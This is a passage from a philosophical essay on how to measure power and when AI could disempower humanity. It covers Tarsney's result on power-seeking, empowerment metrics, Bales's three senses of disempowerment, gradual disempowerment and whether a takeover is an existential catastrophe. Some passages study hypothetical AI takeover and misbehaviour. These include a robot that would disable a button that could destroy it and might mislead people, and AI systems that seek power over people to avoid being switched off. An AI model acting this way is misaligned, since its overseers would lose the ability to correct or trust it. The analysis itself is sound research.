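All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proved that filling these gaps requires assuming more about the agent's goals. His proof holds for three or more outcomes, and the empty site example illustrates it with four.

Suppose an official can have one of two powers. A veto lets her rule out any one of the four uses, and the council then picks from the other three with equal probability. A boost lets her raise the probability of any one use to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

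Anna dislikes only the factory, so it has a utility of 0 for her and the other uses have a utility of 1. With the veto she can rule out the factory and get an expected utility of 1. With the boost she can get at most 5/6, because the factory still has a 1/6 chance. Ben likes only the school. The veto gives him an expected utility of 1/3 and the boost gives him 1/2. Anna should choose the veto, and Ben should choose the boost.

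More generally, a person should choose the veto if her second and third choices are together worth more to her than her best and worst. Tarsney called agents like Anna easy to please and agents like Ben hard to please. Easy-to-please agents want protection from a few bad outcomes, while hard-to-please agents want a better chance of a few good ones.

Treating every outcome alike doesn't settle whether the veto or the boost gives more power. Imagine a population made up almost entirely of people like Anna, in which equal numbers object to each of the four uses. Nobody could say in advance that one use was better than another, yet nearly everyone would choose the veto. In a similar population of people like Ben, nearly everyone would choose the boost. Ranking either option higher therefore gives the wrong prediction for one of the populations, and ranking them equally gives the wrong prediction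 for both.

A complete ranking is easy to invent if it doesn't have to predict choices. One measure Tarsney considered finds the highest probability the agent can give each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. The veto and the boost both score about 0.65. An average over goals, like the one in Turner and colleagues' formula for power, also gives every position a score, but the score depends on which goals are included. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the veto and the boost both average 0.6. Including more goals like Anna's in the average would put the veto ahead.

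### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's negative result matters less when one of the positions gives an agent almost complete control. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every possible lottery, so no expected-utility maximiser can do better in another position. Real agents never have quite that much control, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

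For example, suppose an official could choose any one use of the site and give it a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. Ben's expected utility would rise to 0.97, far above what he could get from the veto or the boost. Anna's would be 0.99, slightly less than the 1 she gets from the veto. As Tarsney noted, near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

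Tarsney's result is therefore more informative about a superhuman AI that has a good chance of taking control of everything than about one of many competitors in a world like today's. In such a world, seeking power is risky and can close off other things an agent wants. He did not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or close to it.

### The older dispute over measuring freedom

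Economists and philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to say how much freedom a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms:

1. Any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
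3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, the only rule that satisfies these axioms is to count the options. By the first axiom, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a bus. Adding a car to both keeps them equal, so a train and a car offer as much freedom as a bus and a car. Repeating such steps shows that all menus of the same length offer equal freedom, and the second and third axioms imply that every longer menu offers more freedom than every shorter one.

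Pattanaik and Xu called this principle "naive". It ranks a menu of three dreadful jobs equal to a menu of three excellent ones, and it treats adding a blue bus to a menu with a red bus as equal to adding a train. The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990) that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what they have reason to value. On that view even the first axiom fails, because being forced to do something dreadful isn't the same as being forced to do what one would have chosen anyway.

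*Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey by Ryan (2012), describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to improve on counting options by grouping similar ones and counting the groups. Two buses that differ only in colour would then count once. But somebody has to decide which options are similar, and some people may care about the colour of a bus.

In 1979, the economist David Kreps developed another approach, which starts from uncertainty about one's own future tastes. A diner who books a table for next week may want a menu with both fish and steak because she doesn't know which she will feel like. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of wanting fish and a 40% chance of wanting steak, and each dish is worth 1 to her only when she wants it, a menu with only fish is worth 0.6 and a menu with both is worth 1. A dish she could never want adds nothing. Kreps's approach explains why people value options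 without counting all of them equally, but it relies on the tastes a person might come to have.

Economists have also ranked menus by several possible preferences at once. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* discusses this approach under the heading "effective freedom". One version ranks a menu higher only if its best option is at least as good by every preference on the list. It cannot rank two menus when the preferences disagree about which is better, as Anna's and Ben's do about the veto and the boost. A version that gives each preference a weight can rank them, but the ranking depends on the weights.

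The philosopher Ian Carter has defended a measure of freedom that doesn't depend on values. In *A Measure of Freedom*, he argued that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. On his account, a person's freedom depends on how many of the conceivable combinations of actions are open to her. Combinations matter because someone with £10 may be free to buy a meal or a book, but not both.

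An example from the philosopher Charles Taylor shows why many people resist such measures. Communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights, while London had religious freedom and many traffic lights. If we counted the acts that each place prevented, Albania might come out as freer. Taylor thought this absurd because religion matters to people far more than crossing the road without waiting. A critique, *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, raises a related difficulty. Both sides agree that more varied options give a person more freedom, other things being equal, but whether options differ significantly seems to depend on values. Carter argued that his measure could account for variety without relying on values.

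Tarsney's result holds even if Carter is right. A physical measure might show that the veto leaves more or fewer combinations of actions open to the official than the boost does, but it wouldn't show which power Anna or Ben would choose or which would serve them better.

### Measuring human power for use by AI systems

Some AI researchers want to measure human power so that they can build systems that protect or increase it. The best-known measure is "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a way to motivate artificial agents that had no other goal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a 2025 paper, restates their definition as:

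empowerment = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *O*ₙ)

The letters *A* stand for a sequence of *n* actions, and *O*ₙ is what the agent observes afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the observation reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of this over every way of choosing the actions, so it measures how much influence an agent could have rather than how much it uses. A woman who can reliably reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 8 = 3. If someone locks her in one room, she has none. A switch that does what she wants 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise gives her about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch.

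The formula contains no goals, but whoever uses it must choose what the observation records and how far ahead to look. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as influence on the world an agent "can perceive". In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that the agent wants to control. If the sensor records only which room the woman is in, her ability to speak to other people doesn't raise her score. The choice of sensor therefore acts as a judgment about what matters to her.

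Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because most differences in the world don't matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot can either connect a panel of seven switches for a person or let her attain whichever of four possible goals she has. The switches have no bearing on any of those goals. She has three turns. With the panel, she can flip one switch or none on each turn, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. With access to her goals, she can reach one of the four on one of the three turns, or none at all, which makes only 13 histories and about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore connect the panel and leave her unable to attain any of her goals.

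Measures of this kind can also miss the difference between influence and useful control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that randomly rearranging the keys on a keyboard doesn't change how much information passes from a user's commands to their results. A typist would still have a great deal of influence over the screen, but she couldn't write what she meant.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure without trying to find out which goals people actually have. They thought that people's preferences change and that their behaviour doesn't reveal them uniquely. Their robot starts instead from a list of goals a person might have, and estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that she would attain each goal *g* if she pursued it. Her power is:

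*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

The sum is roughly the number of goals a person can attain, and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability counts. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum gives power in bits. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each over a different pair of outcomes, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both choices give 1 bit.

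In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot using this measure learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, although it didn't know where she wanted to go. The list of possible goals contained every open square, including those behind the door. If it had contained only the squares on her side of the door, unlocking the door wouldn't have made any of them easier to reach.

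The list can also reverse a ranking. The table compares the veto and the boost on several measures, with ζ = 2 in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

| Measure | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Average highest probability, over all sets of outcomes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Average best expected utility, with uniform random goals | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's formula, with a goal of getting each use | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
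| Heitzig and Potham's formula, with a goal of avoiding each use | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |

The boost scores higher if the possible goals are to get a park, a school, a factory or a car park, while the veto scores higher if the goals are to avoid one of them. Heitzig and Potham suggested that it may be natural to choose goals so that each possible course of events satisfies exactly one. That would favour the first set of goals, and therefore people like Ben.

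Other choices in the paper also involve views about what matters. When it combines the power of several people, it weights the result so that giving more power to one person who already has a choice between two options can never make up for taking away another person's last such choice. This is a moral judgement about equality, though many people would find it fair. The robot also needs a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes. It avoids offering someone so many options that she chooses badly, and the best number of options depends on ζ. For a person whose rationality is set at β = 3, the best number is about 19 when ζ is 2 and about 10 when ζ is 3.

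Some of the resulting behaviour shows that a score can differ greatly from ordinary ideas of power. Heitzig and Potham expected their robot to leave its pause button working in most cases, but often to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave if that made their goals easier to attain. The score would rise in both cases, although many people would say they had lost some control.

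In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived much of the measure from axioms and called its adjustable numbers "normative parameters". They acknowledged that the list of goals can distort the result, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. As one remedy, they considered making every possible state of the world a goal. The score would then depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. Thorstad used Dreamland to raise the same difficulty for counting arguments.

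### Total losses and mixed changes

Tarsney's relations can also help identify when people lose power. Suppose an official with the boost loses it, and the council goes back to drawing from a hat. Her old set of lotteries extended beyond the new one in every direction, so she has lost power whether she is more like Anna or more like Ben. To see this, an observer needs to know which outcomes to distinguish and that the official cares about some more than others, but not which ones she prefers. People with no single consistent goal are a harder case, because these proofs are about agents that maximise expected utility.

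If AI systems killed everyone or left people with no influence over anything important, an observer would need to know very little about human goals to recognise the loss of power, because nothing people did would affect what happened. This would be true even if the AI gave them something they could never have achieved themselves, such as a cure for ageing. Whether they would choose to return to their earlier situation would depend on their goals.

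Moderate changes are much harder to judge. Suppose an AI system takes over planning in the town, and the residents now have the veto instead of the boost. This helps those who fear the factory and hurts those who want the school. To say whether the residents as a group have lost power, someone has to decide how much each kind of influence should count.

Carlsmith's premise is easiest to check when people have lost nearly all their power. A partial loss is much harder to check. Suppose that over ten years AI has given people better medicine and cheaper legal advice but made it harder for them to overrule the institutions that use it. Two observers could agree about everything people can and can't do and still disagree about whether they have lost power, because one gives more weight to health and the other to political control.

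## From AI power to human disempowerment

An AI system could become very powerful without anyone else becoming less so. If it discovered a cheap source of energy, for example, everybody might have more options. The claim that AI systems will gain power is therefore not enough to support Carlsmith's fifth premise, and few writers have offered further support. Bales tried to do so. He assumed that AI systems would seek and gain a lot of power, and that their goals would include no respect for human flourishing. He then distinguished three senses in which people might lose power as a result, which he called domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He asked which of these, if any, would occur.

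### Three senses of disempowerment

For Bales, domination is illegitimate power over someone. One person has power over another, roughly, to the extent that she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. Such power needn't harm him. In an example Bales borrowed from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach acts for the sake of their skills, careers and wellbeing. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the team.

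He mostly stayed neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but thought it plausibly depends in part on whether the holder can use the power against people's interests, or without responding to those interests. Suppose an AI system hires thousands of people to build data centres and pays them well. On one view Allen discusses, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit, so the AI dominates its workers because it hired them for its own ends. On a more lenient view, the AI does not dominate them if they benefit. Both views require some idea of what benefits a worker.

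Judging whether workers have consented requires some idea of what people need. An observer can check whether the workers signed a contract, but their signatures would show little if the AI had already bought every other employer and the only alternative was hunger. We can't explain why that contract is suspect without referring to the workers' needs.

Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, think that the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Bales thought that AI systems as powerful as those he assumed would very plausibly have this ability, so he focused on whether they would use it.

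Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things. Bales focused on one such power, the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worthwhile. AI systems could destroy this capacity without giving anyone orders, for instance by acquiring so much land and energy that people could no longer grow food or heat their homes.

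That is a loss on almost any account of flourishing, but other cases are harder to judge. Suppose AI systems give everyone food, housing and entertainment, and do all the work that anybody would pay for. Whether the systems have incapacitated people depends on whether useful work is part of a flourishing life. We can't always avoid that question by considering only the range of things people can do, because, as the veto and the boost showed, such ranges can't always be ranked without knowing people's goals.

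Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Nobody takes orders from an AI, but people have a say in almost nothing that happens. An observer could tell that people are disenfranchised by finding out who decides what, without any theory of a good life.

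The observer would still need to judge which decisions matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the influence as people's practical ability to shape "consequential objectives", challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining that influence. "Consequential" is mildly evaluative, since people who disagree about which energy policy is best can still agree that energy policy is more consequential than the colour of postboxes.

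Bales acknowledged that some people wouldn't call the Milky Way case disempowerment, because humanity could still build a flourishing civilisation. He found it hard to separate whether the word applies from whether the outcome is undesirable. Of his three senses, disenfranchisement depends least on human interests, but its clearest example is also the one people are most likely to dispute.

### A short argument and its flaw

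The quickest argument from AI power to human disempowerment uses the idea that one party's power always comes at another's expense:

1. Whenever someone has power over others, those others are disempowered.
2. AI systems will gain power to do things.
3. So AI systems will disempower humans.

Bales pointed out that this argument is invalid because "power" has different meanings in the two premises. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and so gain power to do many things, but the patients she cures gain power too. The example of the basketball coach also shows that the first premise is true only of illegitimate power.

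The mistake is easy to make because arguments about AI use the word "power" for both ideas. Carlsmith's definition of power and Turner and colleagues' theorems both concern power to do things. So instrumental convergence supports at most the second premise. Bales considered two ways to repair the argument.

### Power over people

One repair is to argue that AI systems will seek power over people as a means to their other goals. They might seek it to use people's labour, or to stop people from switching them off or building a competitor. Bales found this plausible, but the argument needs several further conditions to show that people would suffer a severe loss of power.

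Whether a powerful AI would disempower humans depends partly on the scope of its goals. A trading system that has a minute to advise on one sale has a narrow goal, which the future of civilisation barely affects. If its goal is instead to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, even slight human interference threatens that goal and every extra hour of human work helps it. Narrow goals make incapacitation and disenfranchisement much less likely, although many systems with narrow goals might together bring them about even if none would alone.

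The AI's abilities also have to fall within a certain range, which Bales called the Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak can't control people, and one that is too strong may have no reason to, because it can do every job better itself and has nothing to fear from them. If abilities improve gradually, some systems will presumably pass through the range in between. But perhaps there is no such range, because any system able to overpower humanity would no longer need its labour or fear its resistance. The danger could also be temporary, with an AI controlling people only until it had no more use for them. The zone is most plausible if abilities are uneven. For example, an AI might be superb at hacking and persuasion but still need people to repair power lines.

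Finally, the argument is simplest if force works better for the AI than trade. Countries sometimes conquer their neighbours for what they produce, but often buy it instead, because war is expensive even for the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, since they could use whatever AI systems they still controlled or ally with its rivals.

Trade also gives both sides a reason to avoid conflict. Bales cited research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely because no single partner is essential. He suggested that trade might therefore best prevent conflict if there were only one advanced AI. This doesn't fit well with the hope of forming alliances, since people can ally with one AI against another only if there is more than one.

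Peaceful trade with AIs could still leave people with less power. Critics accuse China's Belt and Road Initiative and the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, of using economic ties to control weaker countries. An AI might do the same, but proponents of the power-seeking argument would have to explain how voluntary exchange becomes domination.

### Power that uses things up

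The other repair is to argue that AI systems could disempower people through how they gain or use the power to do things, even without controlling anyone. An AI that invents a better way of mining may increase the supply of metal for everyone. But if it uses up a limited supply of easily reached deposits, or steals metal because that is easier than mining it, people will have less. An AI might also use its power in ways that make the world less habitable, such as diverting a river to cool its computers.

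This version doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI can take people's farmland whether those people are useful, dangerous or neither. But it still depends on the scope of the AI's goals, since an AI with modest goals needs few resources. The exception, which Bales compared to a plague of locusts, is that many AIs with modest goals could together take a lot of resources.

Even a very ambitious AI might leave people some resources. If humanity had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack, a purely selfish AI might leave the Earth alone and take the rest of the galaxy. People would then be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

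Bales concluded that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are as capable and ambitious as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose. He thought the existing arguments for those assumptions were speculative, and he guessed that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. The argument from resources is stronger than the argument from control because it has fewer conditions. It also supports incapacitation and disenfranchisement more directly than it supports domination.

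### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Tarsney raised the same problem at the end of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagined friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any order, so in Tarsney's sense they all have absolute power at once. He thought power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. If I insist on olives and you insist on none, I can be sure of getting olives only if you can't stop me.

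The friends' deference matters more here than their shared taste. If one of them hated mushrooms but still accepted whatever anyone suggested, each friend would have as much power as before. A person with opposed aims reduces other people's power by acting on those aims.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Suppose Maya and Tom each put down a coin. Maya wins £1 if the coins match, and Tom wins it if they don't. We can measure each player's power by the best average result they could get, given how the other actually plays. If both always play heads, Maya wins every round, but Tom could win every round by switching to tails. Each has a power of £1, so their total power is £2, although there is only £1 to win. If both learn to choose at random, neither can do better than 50p on average, and the total falls to £1.

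*game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a write-up of research that Turner mentored, reports a proof that power is scarce in games like this one, where the players' winnings always add up to the same amount. Power isn't scarce in that way when all the players want the same result. The cases in between remained open, partly because it is hard to define how closely several agents' aims agree. In the coin game, Tom loses power when Maya stops being predictable, although she takes nothing from him. People could lose power to an AI in the same way if it stopped making mistakes they could exploit.

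#### If people's aims are incoherent

The players in these games have definite aims. If human values are incoherent, an AI can still conflict with what people do, although it is less obvious which human aims it would oppose. The woman who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A still has to live somewhere, uses electricity and would try to stop anyone from demolishing her home. If an AI aims to use the land under all three flats for a data centre, it is competing with her whichever one she chooses. This is true even on the radical view, on which no fact settles what she values, because she still takes up space and can try to keep others out.

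An experiment with simulated people shows that sharing a space can cause much of this competition. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to help one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes, which blocked anyone's path. It was rewarded for increasing the user's influence over future states of the world and wasn't told what either person wanted.

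The researchers then measured how much the bystander's actions still affected what happened, compared with a world containing a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the setup. The rate varied greatly with the objective the assistant was trained on, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. These were simple worlds in which the simulated people couldn't learn to resist, so we can infer little about real offices or cities from the percentages. But the experiments show that one person's gain in power can reduce another's even when the AI has no goal of weakening anyone and hasn't identified anyone's goals.

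Incoherence does matter when a group tries to resist. Recall the three voters whose majorities prefer policy A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose an AI controls only the order of the votes. If it wants C, it can hold a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins. By changing the order, it can get A or B instead. Everyone votes freely and nobody loses any property, but the AI determines the result. If a majority had preferred one policy to both of the others, that policy would have won in any order.

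### Losing influence without a takeover

The arguments so far involve AI systems that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so businesses need people both as customers and as workers.

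If AI can do the work more cheaply than people, firms that keep people in charge will lose out to firms that don't. Workers will then have less to bargain with. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages will have less reason to listen to citizens, as is already true of some governments that depend on oil revenue. If police forces and armies also use AI, a government will no longer need officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

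Trying to fix one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of it requires a "power-grab by AI systems".

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct how 90 of them are used. Decades later it produces 10,000, and people direct 200. They are more than twice as rich as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 2%. This relative disempowerment resembles Bales's disenfranchisement without incapacitation. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Domination fits this scenario less easily, because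 there may be no one with power over everybody else.

Carlsmith's premises don't cover most of this, since he was concerned with AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. Bales mentioned a related possibility, a world too complex for people to understand or shape, but set it aside to study takeover. Christiano came closer in 2019, when he described people losing the ability to steer by anything except what is easy to measure.

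Kulveit and colleagues rely more openly on human preferences than Carlsmith did. They call a social system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, "individually or collectively", and most of their argument is about systems drifting away from that. They admit that the drift is harder to define because culture shapes what people want, but reply that we can still study how different cultures affect people's welfare. Here they replace preferences with welfare, so they still need an evaluative standard.

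Much of the argument doesn't require an account of what people want. Researchers can ask how much of national income goes to workers, how much tax they pay, and whether a strike would still stop anything important. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These measures can show that people have lost bargaining power, but not that the results are further from what people want.

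Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include many processes that speed up the loss of human influence and none that slow it down, as if people would not organise against it. He thinks that people's beliefs about AI will shape events as much as the technology does, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that those who refused to adopt AI would lose to those who did.

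Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but people need some leverage to resist. A general strike is a serious threat only while factories need workers. His objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when people can still withhold something that others need.

### Whose power counts as humanity's

People may first lose power to other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI can disempower individual users, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. The winners might become extremely powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses several ways this could happen, including military seizures of power and economic growth that keeps accelerating.

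To see how accelerating growth could concentrate power, suppose two countries follow the same path, with output in year *t* equal to 100/(10 − *t*), but one is always a year ahead. At the start, the leader produces about 11.1 units and the follower 10. Eight years later they produce 100 and 50. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, the leader's advantage would have stayed at 11%.

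Suppose one person ends up ruling the world through obedient AI systems. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement doesn't apply, because he counts even the "dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. But the dictator may dominate or incapacitate billions of people. Domination and incapacitation happen to individuals, so we can count the people affected, while disenfranchisement happens to the species as a whole. Carlsmith's phrase "nearly all of humanity" suggests that he was counting individuals. His premises exclude this dictator anyway, because the power-seeking is intended.

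Adding up everyone's power doesn't settle the matter either. Imagine ten people on an island who can each attain any one of four goals, which gives each of them 2 bits of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. Then one of them gains 100 bits, and the other nine fall to 0. Average power has risen from 2 bits to 10. But Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose a way of combining people's power in which someone with unlimited power counts for nothing:

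*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

Here *I* is each person's power in bits, the sum is over everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality counts. With ξ = 1, the islanders' score falls from about −1.3 to about −3.2. The average uses the same facts about what each islander can do but shows the group gaining power, so choosing between the two measures requires a view about fairness.

Humanity has no single will that could settle the choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and their institutions. The paper describes control at this scale as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals". People can have this capacity without agreeing on the goals, as voters do when they replace one government with another and later change their minds.

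Under a stricter test, humanity would have power only if it acted on one consistent set of aims. The dictator's aims may well be more consistent than those of eight billion people, so humanity would, strangely, pass this test more easily under the dictatorship than in a world where everyone had some influence.

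## What makes disempowerment a catastrophe

In his first five premises, Carlsmith predicts that people will lose their power, and in the sixth he calls that loss an existential catastrophe. He was 95% confident in the sixth premise but defended it in only a few paragraphs. Critics have objected to it on several grounds, and some of them would welcome a future that belonged to machines.

### Ord's definition

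Carlsmith took his idea of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord argued that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, so it can now destroy itself before learning to avoid fatal mistakes.

For Ord, humanity's potential depends on the set of futures still open to it. He deliberately didn't say how to measure potential, but suggested two possibilities: the value of the best future still open, or the expected value of the future if people followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith also considered the expected value of the future given what is actually likely to happen.

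These measures can disagree about a takeover. Suppose the future could be great (worth 100), decent (worth 40) or empty (worth 0), with these chances:

| | Great | Decent | Empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the best policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62 |
| People do what they are likely to do | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| An AI takes over | 1% | 9% | 90% | 4.6 |

The best open future is worth 100 in every row, because the AI could build the great future if it wanted to, so by that measure the takeover destroys nothing. Carlsmith pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that wonderful futures are "open" to an AI or a totalitarian regime only in the sense that he is free to jump out of a window. Expected value does reflect the loss, falling from 30 to 4.6. But it would also fall if astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought,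 and it would be odd to call that discovery a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the choice between lost potential and lost expected value, and considered what kind of probabilities a definition should use.

Daniel Dewey once suggested defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available, which might seem to avoid having to value futures. A critic quoted in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* replied that an objective count of options would probably reduce to physical quantities, such as how many particles and how much energy people have. The empowerment measure has the same problem, as the panel of seven useless switches showed.

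Ord said that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into existence. *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that he used the term because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If AI systems responded to moral reasons and built a flourishing civilisation, they could be fulfilling humanity's potential even after the last human had died. Ord's definition therefore doesn't inherently favour the human species, and whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems are like.

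### Carlsmith's defence of the premise

Carlsmith accepted that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems that took power then created a good future. One reason to hope for this is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want the same things because those things are right. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out this convergence, since it concerns only which minds are possible.

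Carlsmith thought the rightness of a goal was a bad reason to expect intelligent systems to converge on it. If engineers program a system to lose at chess, more intelligence will make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

Carlsmith found other reasons for convergence harder to assess. Intelligent agents might learn to cooperate, for example, because each does better when the others cooperate. But that incentive depends on how much power the agents have over one another, and an AI much more powerful than people might gain little by treating them well. Intelligent, strategic humans have also committed plenty of atrocities. Carlsmith briefly mentioned other possibilities, such as that the AI systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives or partly share human aims.

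He didn't base the premise on humans having "some deep right to power over AI systems we build". He thought some of those systems may have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with conscious, cooperative AI may be the right path. But he wanted people to choose that path deliberately, understanding what they were doing and why, and he thought they currently have very little idea how to tell which AI systems deserve moral concern. The problem may also be hard to postpone, since Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers who create systems deserving moral concern would find it extremely difficult to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them.

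The appeal to choice doesn't support the premise on its own. An existential catastrophe involves a drastic loss of value, and a future nobody chose isn't necessarily less valuable. A surgeon who operates on a man without his consent wrongs him, but the man may still recover completely. Calling an imposed future catastrophic requires assuming either that the imposition is itself an enormous loss, or that the future is likely to be much worse than one people would choose with more understanding. Carlsmith's remarks about needing time to develop maturity suggest he mainly had the second reason in mind.

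### Five standards and three takeovers

Several evaluative standards could support the sixth premise, and an outcome that is bad by one may not be bad by another. We can compare the standards using three hypothetical takeovers that nobody intended. In *extinction*, AI systems kill everyone and then count grains of sand forever. In *comfort*, they rule permanently and look after people well, giving them health, friends and entertainment but no say in anything important. In *replacement*, the human species ends and AI minds with rich, happy lives take its place.

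| Standard | What it assumes about humans | Extinction | Comfort | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of human preferences | People have preferences that someone can compare and combine | Condemns | Condemns if enough people want to govern themselves | Condemns if people oppose it |
| Human welfare | Some things are good or bad for people, whatever they choose | Condemns | Accepts, unless self-government is part of a good life | Condemns any killing; less clear if people simply have no more children |
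| Freedom from domination | People have a claim not to live under power they can't hold to account | Condemns the killing, but not the absence of later generations | Condemns | Condemns the way it happens, but not the result |
| Impartial value | Human lives matter, but no more than equally good lives of other kinds | Condemns if human lives would have been good overall | Depends on what the AI does elsewhere | Accepts, and may welcome |
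| Keeping options open | People can come to understand the choice better and act on what they learn | Condemns | Condemns if irreversible | Condemns if irreversible |

If we judge disempowerment by people's preferences, the answer depends on when they hold those preferences. Most people today might hate the idea of living comfortably under AI rule, but an AI that controlled schools and entertainment could raise a generation that loved it. If we counted only the preferences people have after a takeover, the AI could make its own rule acceptable. Yet counting only current preferences would let people today veto anything their grandchildren might come to want.

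A welfare standard avoids that difficulty because it can treat something as bad for people even when they have learned to like it. But if only health, pleasure and friendship make a life go well, people under a kind AI might be better off than people today, and losing control would be worth accepting. Defenders of the premise would have to show that governing oneself is also good for people, perhaps in the way that an adult is worse off if her parents make every decision for her, however wisely.

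Freedom from domination, which concerns one of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, gives the clearest reason to object to a comfortable life under an AI's power. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and people who can't remove or challenge an AI depend entirely on it continuing to treat them well. But this standard gives little reason to object to a universe with nobody in it, because nobody there lives under anyone's power.

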